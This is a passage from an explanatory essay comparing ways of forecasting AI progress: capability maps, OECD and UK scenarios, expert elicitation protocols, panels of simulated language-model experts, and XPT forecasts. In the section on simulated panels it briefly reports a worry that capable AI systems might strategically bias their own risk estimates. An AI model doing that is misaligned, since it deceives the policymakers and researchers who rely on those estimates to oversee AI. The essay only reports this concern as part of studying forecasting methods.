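- to acting in environments where rewards come long after actions, since it has to remember what it did;
- to reasoning by analogy, since it has to compare a new case with earlier ones.

The 2021 paper lists three candidate canaries, one of which is flexible memory. Another is the ability to form abstract representations whose parts a system can separate and recombine. This includes *variable binding*, or attaching a symbol to something the system has learned so that it can reuse it elsewhere. Cremer and Whittlestone think forming such representations underlies grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. The third is *positing unobservables*, the ability to work with things that aren't visible in a scene, such as another person's intentions.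 On their map, this ability depends on forming abstract concepts and leads to reasoning about causes.

The list of 34 shows that interviews can produce a lot of concrete material. The canaries are much less secure, partly because they depend on how finely the milestones are divided. Two of flexible memory's five arrows point to "learning from dynamic data" and "continual learning", which the paper describes in almost the same words and justifies with the same sentence. Flexible memory would have four outgoing arrows if these were counted as one ability, and could have seven if continual learning were divided into three. Counting arrows makes sense only if the milestones are roughly similar in size, and object permanence and common sense clearly aren't.

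The list also changed between the two papers. In 2020, Cremer and Whittlestone found two canaries, and positing unobservables wasn't one of them. The milestones came from the same 25 interviews both times, so its addition reflects how they drew or read the map. They call the map far from definitive, and in 2020 they described it as one of many possible maps.

The trial therefore didn't test the group step, in which experts with different views have to agree on arrows. This step is supposed to make the framework shared, and it may be the hardest. Cremer and Whittlestone cite an earlier survey by Seth Baum and colleagues in which experts found many different relationships between AI milestones plausible. In 2020 Cremer and Whittlestone wanted to follow up with a full study involving more experts, and in 2021 they again called for researchers to try the method in practice.

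### Worries about the map

Cremer and Whittlestone expect some milestones to break up into smaller ones as researchers come to understand them, and expect researchers to discover unforeseen connections. Either change would alter the number of outgoing arrows, so a milestone could become a canary, or stop being one, without any change in what AI can do. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest marking the doubtful arrows on the map, and expect maps for narrow, near-term questions to be more reliable than a map for something as broad as HLMI.

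A wrong map could lead a government to spend money and attention on the wrong milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone would rather monitor a few canaries too many than miss an important one, so they suggest a low threshold for what counts as a canary. This is reasonable if monitoring is cheap, but it makes the map less useful. If half of the 34 milestones counted as canaries, the official would again have a long list of indicators and little idea which to watch.

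Cremer and Whittlestone's main defence of shared maps is that without them, governments would either not plan ahead or rely on the guesses of individual scholars, which the two expect to be wrong more often. They also point out that researchers already rely on private maps whenever they choose one project over another, so a group exercise mostly makes existing assumptions explicit. This is plausible, but they have no data to support it, and they accept that only tracking a map's predictions would show how accurate it is. Discussion also creates a risk that a persuasive person will pass an error on to everyone, which averaging separate forecasts avoids.

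They also worry that a good map would speed up the research it describes, because a list of abilities that unlock many others is also a list of attractive research projects. Cremer and Whittlestone think the benefits to the public of knowing what may be coming probably outweigh this risk, as citizens currently know far less than AI developers do. That balance depends largely on who learns something new from the map. Specialists already know the limitations of their own methods, so a rough map would mostly inform outsiders. But specialists could also learn from a detailed map that combined the knowledge of machine learning researchers, psychologists and biologists, which is what the method aims to produce.

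Finally, a canary is useful only if some time passes between the warning and the event. If a system learned to notice its own mistakes and was doing most remote office work three months later, the map would have been right, but the city with the retraining scheme would have had no time to act on the warning. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that later maps could include estimates of how long each step will take, which would make them more like forecasts.

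### The OECD's four scenarios

Scenario writers can describe several futures side by side, so they don't need experts to agree on a single path to advanced AI. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy.

In *Progress Stalls*, the best systems of 2030 can do roughly what those of 2025 could. In *Progress Slows*, they can handle clearly defined tasks that take a person hours or days. In *Progress Continues*, they can do many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person about a month. In *Progress Accelerates*, they match or surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks, although robots still lag behind. Each scenario has a historical precedent. The precedent for *Progress Stalls* is the passenger aircraft, whose speed rose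 greatly between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The precedent for *Progress Accelerates* is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster and faster after 2000 as new methods appeared.

Hobbs and colleagues describe the scenarios using the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that compare AI with human abilities. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped to develop the scales, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. Each scale runs from level 1, which covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving web pages, to level 5, which covers everything people can do in that area. AI reaches a level when the best systems perform robustly and reliably at that level, even if no single system has every ability up to it.

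The ratings are based on test results where good tests exist. Researchers have tested language and vision for decades, but there are no formal tests for areas such as creativity and social interaction, and few for the higher levels of any scale. Experts used their judgement to fill these gaps. Another 25 researchers reviewed the scales in late 2024. The table shows the ratings of AI at that time and the ratings Hobbs and colleagues gave each scenario for 2030.

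| Ability | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
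| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The numbers are less exact than they look. The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert, so a 5 doesn't always mean the same thing. The step from 2 to 3 may also be much larger on one scale than on another.

To write the scenarios, Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research literature and interviewed nine specialists in computer science, robotics and AI security. They asked what level of performance each interviewee expected by 2030, what the best systems would still be unable to do, and what evidence pointed either way. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures then reviewed the drafts. Hobbs and colleagues call the ratings for 2030 hypothetical. They give no rule for turning the experts' answers into a 3 or a 4 when they present the ratings or describe the interviews, so another team with the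 same interviews might well choose different numbers.

One part of the process follows explicit rules. Hobbs and colleagues took METR's estimates of the longest tasks AI could complete half the time in 2025 and extended them to mid-2030. For Progress Stalls, they assumed this length would double once more and then stay the same. For Progress Slows, they made each doubling take 30% longer. For Progress Continues, they kept the current rate, and for Progress Accelerates, they made each doubling 10% faster than the one before. For software tasks, these rules give lengths of about 4 hours, 2 days, 24 days and more than a month, respectively.

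Each scenario also has two variants in which some abilities advance more than others, which a single date for HLMI can't express. In a variant of Progress Continues called *Forgetful AI*, developers don't find a good way for systems to keep learning. The rating for knowledge, learning and memory is therefore 3 instead of 4, and the ratings for social interaction and problem solving are also one level lower because both depend on memory. These dependencies resemble the arrows on Cremer and Whittlestone's map.

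Hobbs and colleagues give the scenarios no probabilities because they think the uncertainty is too great. But the experts they interviewed expected levels of performance in 2030 in line with Progress Slows and Progress Continues, although all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. A reader who sees four scenarios side by side may assume that each has about a one-in-four chance, but the interviewees don't seem to have believed that.

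### The UK government's five scenarios

The OECD scenarios differ mainly in how capable AI becomes. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also covers who controls AI, how people use it and how it affects jobs. It updates the scenarios the office developed in 2023.

For that original set, the office worked with more than 70 experts. It identified five *critical uncertainties*, factors that are very important and very hard to predict: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. It then defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

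To narrow these down, the office used *morphological analysis*, which means checking every outcome against every other and removing combinations whose outcomes don't make sense together. If the experts decide that one outcome for access can't occur alongside one outcome for safety, eight combinations disappear, because the other three uncertainties could each have gone either way (2³ = 8). A mistaken judgement about one pair would therefore wrongly remove eight possible futures. The office was left with 13 combinations. The experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the office expanded these into full narratives.

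The experts didn't vote for the most likely combinations, so the final selection doesn't show how probable any outcome is. In the 2026 set, AI progress slows in two of the five scenarios, but this doesn't mean the office sees a 40% chance of a slowdown.

For the 2026 version, the office separated job losses from adoption, since firms might use AI widely without replacing many workers. This brought the number of uncertainties to six, each now on a scale from 1 to 5. The office rewrote the evidence and all five narratives using workshops and peer review. It left out any response by the UK government so that officials can test different policies against the same future. This also makes the scenarios harder to score, because in reality the government will respond.

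A forecast of AI capability can miss differences in how firms use AI and what happens to workers. Two of the narratives, *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy*, both score 3 for capability, and in both, AI can automate most of a remote worker's tasks by 2030. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, firms mainly use AI to produce more, and unemployment remains stable. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many of their remote roles, unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Even if Anna, Ben and Clara agreed on the exact year in which AI will be able to do most remote office work, the city would still not know which of these futures to prepare for.

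The Government Office for Science argues that scenarios suit deep uncertainty, in which people don't know the full range of possible outcomes and can't resolve the matter by calculating probabilities. But someone still has to decide which outcomes are plausible enough to include, and the two frameworks differ on this. Hobbs and colleagues, who used information up to October 2025, include a future in which AI stays at about its 2025 level. The Government Office for Science leaves that future out, and even its lowest capability score describes systems substantially better than those of 2026. It had newer evidence. It reports that by February 2026 the best models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours half the time, which is three times the length Hobbs and colleagues gave for mid-2030 in their Progress Stalls scenario. Neither framework gives probabilities, but leaving out a plateau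 is still a judgement about how likely one is, though the newer evidence may be a good reason for it.

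## The case for building the framework first and then asking for numbers

Experts can also agree on a framework first and then give probabilities for its parts. Cremer and Whittlestone allow for this when they suggest adding time estimates to later maps. The aim is to keep the explanation that a date alone lacks and still produce a number that a city can compare with the cost of a retraining scheme.

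### Two experts who disagree about one thing

Dan and Eva, two hypothetical AI researchers, agree that AGI by 2035 depends mainly on whether current methods suffice or somebody still has to invent something new. They also agree that its probability is 70% if current methods suffice and 10% if they don't. But Dan thinks there is an 80% chance that they suffice, and Eva thinks there is a 20% chance. If *s* is that chance, each expert's total is

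*P(AGI by 2035) = 0.7s + 0.1(1 − s)*,

which gives 58% for Dan and 22% for Eva. A researcher who asked only for the totals would pool them into 40%. She would get the same 40% from two people who agreed on everything and put *s* at 50%, so the pooled forecast hides the fact that Dan and Eva differ on a single question.

Once they know this, they can look for evidence on that question. Suppose they agree that a system that learns a new job from experience, as an employee does, is four times as likely to appear by 2028 if current methods suffice as if they don't. If one appears, Dan's odds that current methods suffice rise from 4:1 to 16:1, and Eva's rise from 1:4 to 1:1. Their probabilities for AGI by 2035 become 66% and 40%, and the gap between them shrinks from 36 points to 26. Nobody could work out this update from the pooled 40% alone.

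Pooling gets harder if Dan and Eva also disagree about how likely AGI by 2035 is if current methods suffice. Suppose Dan says 90% and Eva says 50%, with everything else unchanged. Their totals are then 74% and 18%, which average to 46%. If the researcher instead averages their answers to each question and then calculates the total, she gets 40%. The results differ because Dan is both more confident that current methods suffice and more optimistic about how fast they will work, and averaging each answer separately leaves out that connection. It is usually safer to calculate each expert's total, pool the totals, and use the individual answers to explain why the totals differ.

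### Four protocols for getting the numbers

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes Delphi as a series of anonymous rounds in which experts start from the same briefing material and give written reasons for their estimates. After each round, a facilitator shares a summary that includes the reasoning behind unusually high and low answers, and the rounds continue until the answers converge. Eva might discover that Dan counts better memory as a current method, while she counts it as a new one. But people may also move towards the group's average just because it is the average. Lorenz and Fritz found that members of a human panel on ransomware moved towards the average without mentioning it in their reasons.

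A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. Participants also drop out, although Saeri and colleagues kept 214 of their 272 experts through all three rounds. The researchers first tested their questions on a pilot group and found that their lower limit for a "catastrophic" harm, $10 billion in losses, was below some estimates of the damage AI already causes. Without the pilot, the experts would have given probabilities for a catastrophe that had arguably already happened.

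The *IDEA protocol*, a modified Delphi, takes its name from its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first study the question and answer it alone. They then see one another's anonymous answers and discuss them with a facilitator, mainly to clear up differences in meaning and share evidence. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically, so nobody has to agree with the group.

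To estimate a quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. Starting with the extremes is supposed to reduce overconfidence. If Eva's best guess for some milestone is 5 years, with a range of 2 to 12 years and 60% confidence, the organisers can widen her range to a standard 80% confidence by multiplying the distance from her best guess to each end by 80/60. Her new range is 1 to about 14 years.

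*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses IDEA to estimate how much language models help people cause harm. The same experts estimate every parameter in a model, because working on one often helps with the others. Their ranges cover only uncertainty within the model, so an expert who doubts the model itself has to say so separately.

In *SHELF*, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, organisers try to get the group to agree on a single distribution. Each expert first writes down a plausible range, a median and usually quartiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to the group, and the experts explain why theirs differ. The group then tries to agree on the curve that a rational, impartial observer would draw after listening to the discussion. The facilitator reads out what that curve implies, for example a 10% chance of more than 30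 years, and the group adjusts it if that sounds wrong. This produces something close to a shared framework for one number, with the same risk that persuasive experts will sway the group.

Cooke's weighting method, known as the *classical model*, relies on test questions from the experts' own field, to which only the organisers know the answers. For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many questions, the true answers should fall into these bins in shares of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Cooke measures the mismatch as

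*D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)*,

where *N* is the number of test questions, *sᵢ* the actual share in bin *i* and *pᵢ* the expected one. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance.

On a test of 20 questions, an expert gets a calibration score of about 0.62 if her ranges contain 16 of the true answers, split evenly around her medians, with two answers above the ranges and two below. An expert whose ranges contain only 10, with five answers above and five below, scores about 0.0001, and almost any threshold would exclude him. The organisers weight each expert who passes by the product of the calibration score and an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.

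### Tests against a simple average

Researchers have compared these protocols with simple averaging mostly in fields where they can look up the answers. In a 1999 review of Delphi experiments, Rowe and Wright found twelve studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than averages of people who didn't interact, two in which they were less accurate and two in which they were about equal. Many Delphi experiments used students, though, so the result may not apply to specialists.

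The evidence for Cooke's performance weights comes from professional panels. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) compared methods using 530 experts and 580 test questions. Pooling the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result improved on the plain average of their medians by 46%. Performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the gain therefore came from asking for full distributions, which needs no test questions.

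Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, objected in 2008 that performance weights look better than they are when researchers test them on the same questions they used to set them. Colson and Cooke (2017) responded by setting the weights on some of the test questions and scoring them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. This is good evidence that they help on average, but they don't always change the answer. In 2019, Bamber and colleagues used Cooke's method to ask 22 experts how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Lorenz and Fritz note that for 2050 under strong warming, the performance-weighted median was close to the equal-weighted one.

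Test questions for AGI would be much harder to write. A volcanologist can estimate last year's gas emissions from a volcano she doesn't study, using much the same knowledge she needs for the question the organisers care about. There is no similar set of past cases in which AI methods did or didn't suffice for AGI. The organisers could ask when famous breakthroughs happened, but AI researchers already know the dates.

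They could also ask for next year's benchmark scores, as LEAP does with some of its near-term questions. But someone can be good at extending a trend without knowing whether it leads to AGI. The questions also aren't independent. In a year of fast progress, all twenty scores might come out high, and a habitual optimist would get a large weight for what was really one correct guess. A 2018 survey at three AI conferences included calibration questions, and it was apparently the first timeline survey to do so.

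### A map with forecasts on it

In *A holistic framework for forecasting transformative AI*, Ross Gruetzemacher (2019) tries to build the combined approach for AI. The paper argues against forecasts that consist only of dates and proposes a method called *judgmental distillation mapping*. The organisers start with a large amount of material, including historical indicators, publication and patent data, and scenarios from earlier work with experts. They distil this into a smaller map of future technologies that could lead to transformative AI, and combine many kinds of forecasts to put probabilities on the timing.

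The map has to stay small. Gruetzemacher expects 6 to 30 scenarios on it, where a "scenario" is often a single future technology. Scenario network mapping, a related but purely qualitative method, typically has 30 to 50, which participants select from several hundred. The difference makes sense because every item on a map with forecasts also needs numbers. *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* lists the forecasting method's main weaknesses as the large amount of resources it takes and its need for a diverse group of experts.

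Gruetzemacher developed and demonstrated two new mapping methods in his dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2020). He also used Delphi to produce a research agenda, without forecasting any dates. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) invited 32 experts to suggest what researchers on AI forecasting should study. Fifteen took part, and 12 of them rated the suggestions for importance and feasibility. Their priorities included finding ways to validate forecasts that have only partly resolved and making forecasts useful for action.

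### When experts dispute the structure

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project set out to build a computer model of the debate about catastrophic risks from AI. Its nodes are the hypotheses people disagree on, its links show how one hypothesis affects another, and its outputs are the probabilities of different kinds of failure. The obvious next step would have been to show experts the model, correct its structure, collect a probability distribution for each node, and calculate the outcomes from thousands of random draws from these distributions.

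The team decided that it couldn't start by asking for numbers, because respondents might mean different things by HLMI or reject the concept altogether. A question about *mesa-optimisers*, trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach a goal, would also get most of its usable answers from researchers who already worry about them, because others may not know the term well enough to answer.

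The project therefore turned to *pile sorting*, a technique from anthropology and sociology. A participant receives cards with terms from AI and AI safety, groups them in whatever way seems useful, and explains the groups aloud. She can add cards, or copy one that belongs in two places. If Dan puts "better memory" with "larger models" and Eva puts it with "new methods", the researchers have found a disagreement before anyone has given a probability. The team had tested this internally but not yet with outside experts. Long discussions were the only good way it had found to summarise the results.

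The team also planned to include *meta-uncertainties*, which are doubts about the whole exercise, such as whether long-term forecasting works at all and whether the model has the right structure. A decision-maker who distrusts long-range forecasts could then give the model's conclusions less weight. This is more honest than leaving the doubts out, but someone still has to put a number on them, with even less evidence than there is for the model's other numbers.

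*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, avoided the need for a single agreed model. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They first asked each person for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then asked which events would change that probability a lot and were at least 10% likely. They turned the answers into 75 questions with clear resolution rules. Eight superforecasters gave a probability for each event and said how their view on extinction would change if it did or didn't happen.

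The researchers ranked the questions by *value of information*, which depends on how far a forecaster expects the answer to move her estimate. For example, a forecaster might give extinction a 10% chance and a certain warning event a 20% chance. If the event would raise her extinction estimate to 30% and its absence would lower it to 5%, the answer moves her estimate by an average of 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points. An event that would raise her estimate to 60%, but has only a 1% chance of happening, would move it by an average of 1 point.

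Questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites (*p* = 0.025). Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten popular ones. But the best question, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, achieved only about 6% of the maximum possible value. The scores come from the forecasters' own predictions of how they would change their minds, so they don't show that the questions were good indicators of what will happen. McCaslin and colleagues call the process labour-intensive and recommend it for especially important topics. For most others, they suggest shorter interviews with one or two questions each.

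### Probabilities that the structure creates

A framework can also push the final number up or down before any expert gives an opinion. If AGI requires ten steps and an expert gives each a 70% chance, the product is under 3%. If she instead considers five independent routes to AGI, each with a 20% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 67%.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies many such steps, and it considers whether this is a trick, since anyone who accepts the structure is nearly guaranteed a low result. Its defence is that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. For instance, it assumes that a world on track for AGI faces a lower risk from natural pandemics but higher risks from war and regulation. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, but it is hard to do consistently. If two steps each have a 50% chance,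 but success at the first raises the chance of the second to 90%, the chance that both succeed is 45%. An expert who forgets the link will answer 25%.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, though this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at one step of a cyberattack is probably good at the others too. But modelling the dependencies between parameters is a lot of work, because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten. Several workshop participants doubted that the extra detail was worth adding when the data are so poor, since it can make a guess look more accurate than it is.

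Jackson and colleagues would use several models with different structures and compare the results. If the models agree, the conclusion is less likely to depend on how one team structured its model. If they disagree, the modellers can look for the assumption that causes the difference. For Dan and Eva, this might mean estimating the probability of AGI by 2035 once from methods and once from computing power. The models could still share a mistake, so agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears.

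### Panels of language models

Estimating each number on a map takes experts' time. The workshop participants thought people who understand both a risk and current AI would give the most valid estimates, but few such people exist. Superforecasters might replace them on some questions, although the participants weren't sure this would work on highly technical ones. Some researchers now ask language models to play the role of experts instead.

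Lorenz and Fritz give each of five simulated panellists a persona, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer, and also use a language model as the facilitator. In one test, the panellists estimated how often an AI agent succeeds at cybersecurity tasks after seeing the results of other agents. They answered once, without feedback. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025. Simply averaging the other agents' results gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

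They also repeated an earlier study of how likely people are to succeed at developing malware with help from language models of different strengths. Its two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points on average. The simulated GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of them by only 5 points, and the simulated Opus 4.1 panel by 12.8. Simulated panels can therefore give answers in the human range, but that isn't a very demanding standard when the human panels differ so much.

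Repeating an exercise is also easier with a simulated panel than with a human one, because nobody has to be called back. In a ransomware study, most of the simulated panellists misread a question about the size of a ransom payment. Their briefing listed a typical payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that the victim pays, and they multiplied the two, though the question was only about the payment. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the written reasoning, clarified the question and ran it again. The new GPT-5.1 estimates were within 6% of the human median.

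Five personas are not five independent experts, though. On the ransomware questions, personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 points at first and by only 0.5 after feedback. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points, and feedback barely reduced this. The panels also did worse on long extrapolations, and forecasting an AGI date requires one. For ice-sheet melt by 2050 under strong warming, both panels gave a median of about 65 mm of sea-level rise, roughly half the human figure of 120 mm. For 2300, the panels' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

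Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose future or risks the modellers are trying to assess. Training data shape those estimates, and more capable systems might bias them strategically. Policymakers may also trust a simulated panel less than a human one with the same track record. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining simulated and human panels, with people overseeing the automated estimates.

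### The XPT forecasts in Epoch's model

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) makes it possible to compare direct forecasts with the results of putting forecasters' numbers into someone else's model. In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks for the Forecasting Research Institute. Some of the tournament's questions matched inputs to the Direct Approach, a timeline model that the research group Epoch published in May 2023.

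Epoch's model uses scaling laws, which relate an AI system's performance to the computing power used to train it, to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need. It then projects spending and improvements in algorithms to estimate when developers could reach that amount. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, replaced three of Epoch's inputs with XPT forecasts and left the rest unchanged.

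| | Epoch's inputs | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly progress in algorithms, in powers of ten | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run at the start | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Model's median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
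| Direct answer for 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

The superforecasters' direct probability was about a fourteenth of the one the model produced from their inputs. Much of the gap may come from different definitions. The direct question counted transformative AI as arriving only if world output in some year exceeded its previous annual peak by more than 15%. Output normally grows by about 3% a year. The model instead estimates when developers will have enough computing power to train such a system. People might then take decades to put it to use, or regulation and shortages might keep growth below 15% permanently.

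The samples differ less than the definitions do. The direct answers come from a survey after the tournament, which not every participant completed, and about a third of the "experts" who forecast the inputs specialised in neither AI nor existential risk in general. These differences could shift the figures somewhat, but they can hardly explain a gap of almost fifty points.

The forecasters also never endorsed Epoch's estimate of the computing power required, on which the 53% depends. A superforecaster could consistently hold both views. She might accept 53% as the probability if the model is right, give the model a 30% chance of being right, and think that such systems would have a 25% chance of causing 15% growth by 2070. If she sees no other way for that growth to happen, her total is 0.53 × 0.30 × 0.25, or about 4%. The 30% and 25% are invented, because nobody asked the forecasters for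 those probabilities.

The direct figure is also hard to reconcile with an earlier forecast. During the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability for the same kind of growth by 2100 was 2.75%. In the later survey, they gave 3.75% for 2070, even though such growth must be at least as likely by 2100 as by 2070. They may have changed their minds in between, or they may find it hard to tell such small probabilities apart, but in either case the second decimal place means very little.

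The 3.75% is the better record of what superforecasters believed about explosive economic growth, because they answered that question themselves. It is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do most human work. The 53% is closer to that second question, but it is the output of Epoch's model with very cautious inputs, not a superforecaster's forecast. At the assumed growth rate of 11% a year from $35 million in 2024, spending on the largest training run would reach only about $530 million in 2050. Hadshar found that growth in spending explained more of the difference from Epoch's own result than any other input. A reader who expects faster growth and accepts Epoch's estimate of the computing power required should therefore expect the model to give a probability above 53%.

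## Which approach has predicted AI progress better

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including some about AI. On those AI questions and in more recent surveys, pooled forecasts mostly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, the standard tests of what systems can do. Shared frameworks have hardly any track record, because the people who make them seldom specify what would prove them wrong.

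### The tournament's resolved questions

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants went through four stages of deliberation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They had an incentive to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The 38 resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

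The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
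| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, 2.3% and 8.6% have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. One miss is weak evidence, since an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, but AI scores on the other three tests were also much higher than either group expected.

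The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four. These results aren't independent, since language models improved unexpectedly fast and that could have raised all the scores together. If the four results count as one surprise, they favour the experts' forecasts by only about 2 to 1 or 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios between the columns gives about 65 to 1, but that would be the right figure only if the results were independent.

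In climate technology, the experts again expected more progress than the superforecasters, but this time they were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The AI experts may have understood something that the superforecasters missed, or experts may generally expect a lot from their own field and happened to be right in AI.

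Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

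Pooling the participants' forecasts by taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between a typical participant and one who beats 84% of the others. Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. There is weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

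The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the success of these rules partly to the mix of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat on the use of nuclear weapons, but it would have been terrible for the MATH benchmark. The comparison covers all the questions together, so it doesn't show that a trend line would have beaten the pooled forecast on the AI questions alone.

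The resolved questions also don't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. Participants' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of risk up to 2100. Short-term skill might still carry over to long-term forecasts, but the most accurate participants didn't lean clearly towards high or low estimates, so their record can't settle which are right.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

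### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

LEAP's panellists had seen three more years of progress than the XPT's participants, but at least one of their forecasts was soon out of date. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, even if models do worse on later sets of problems.

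This jump is less dramatic than it looks because GPT-5.2 was tested on only 15 problems and solved five. According to a comment below the post, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A system that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. Luck is an unlikely explanation for a single model's score, but it becomes more plausible when only the best score among many models counts. The panel's forecast was still too low, but perhaps by less than the two percentages suggest.

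LEAP's forecasts for METR's benchmark had not yet resolved when the Forecasting Research Institute published them, but progress was already close to the medians. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, and the public's was 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's median and 18 minutes short of the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that more than seven months of the year remained.

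A pool of people who expected rapid progress did better on benchmarks. The AI Digest, a website about AI, recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through its newsletter and the social network X, to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning problems, and a score of 1 matches human experts.

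| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
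| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

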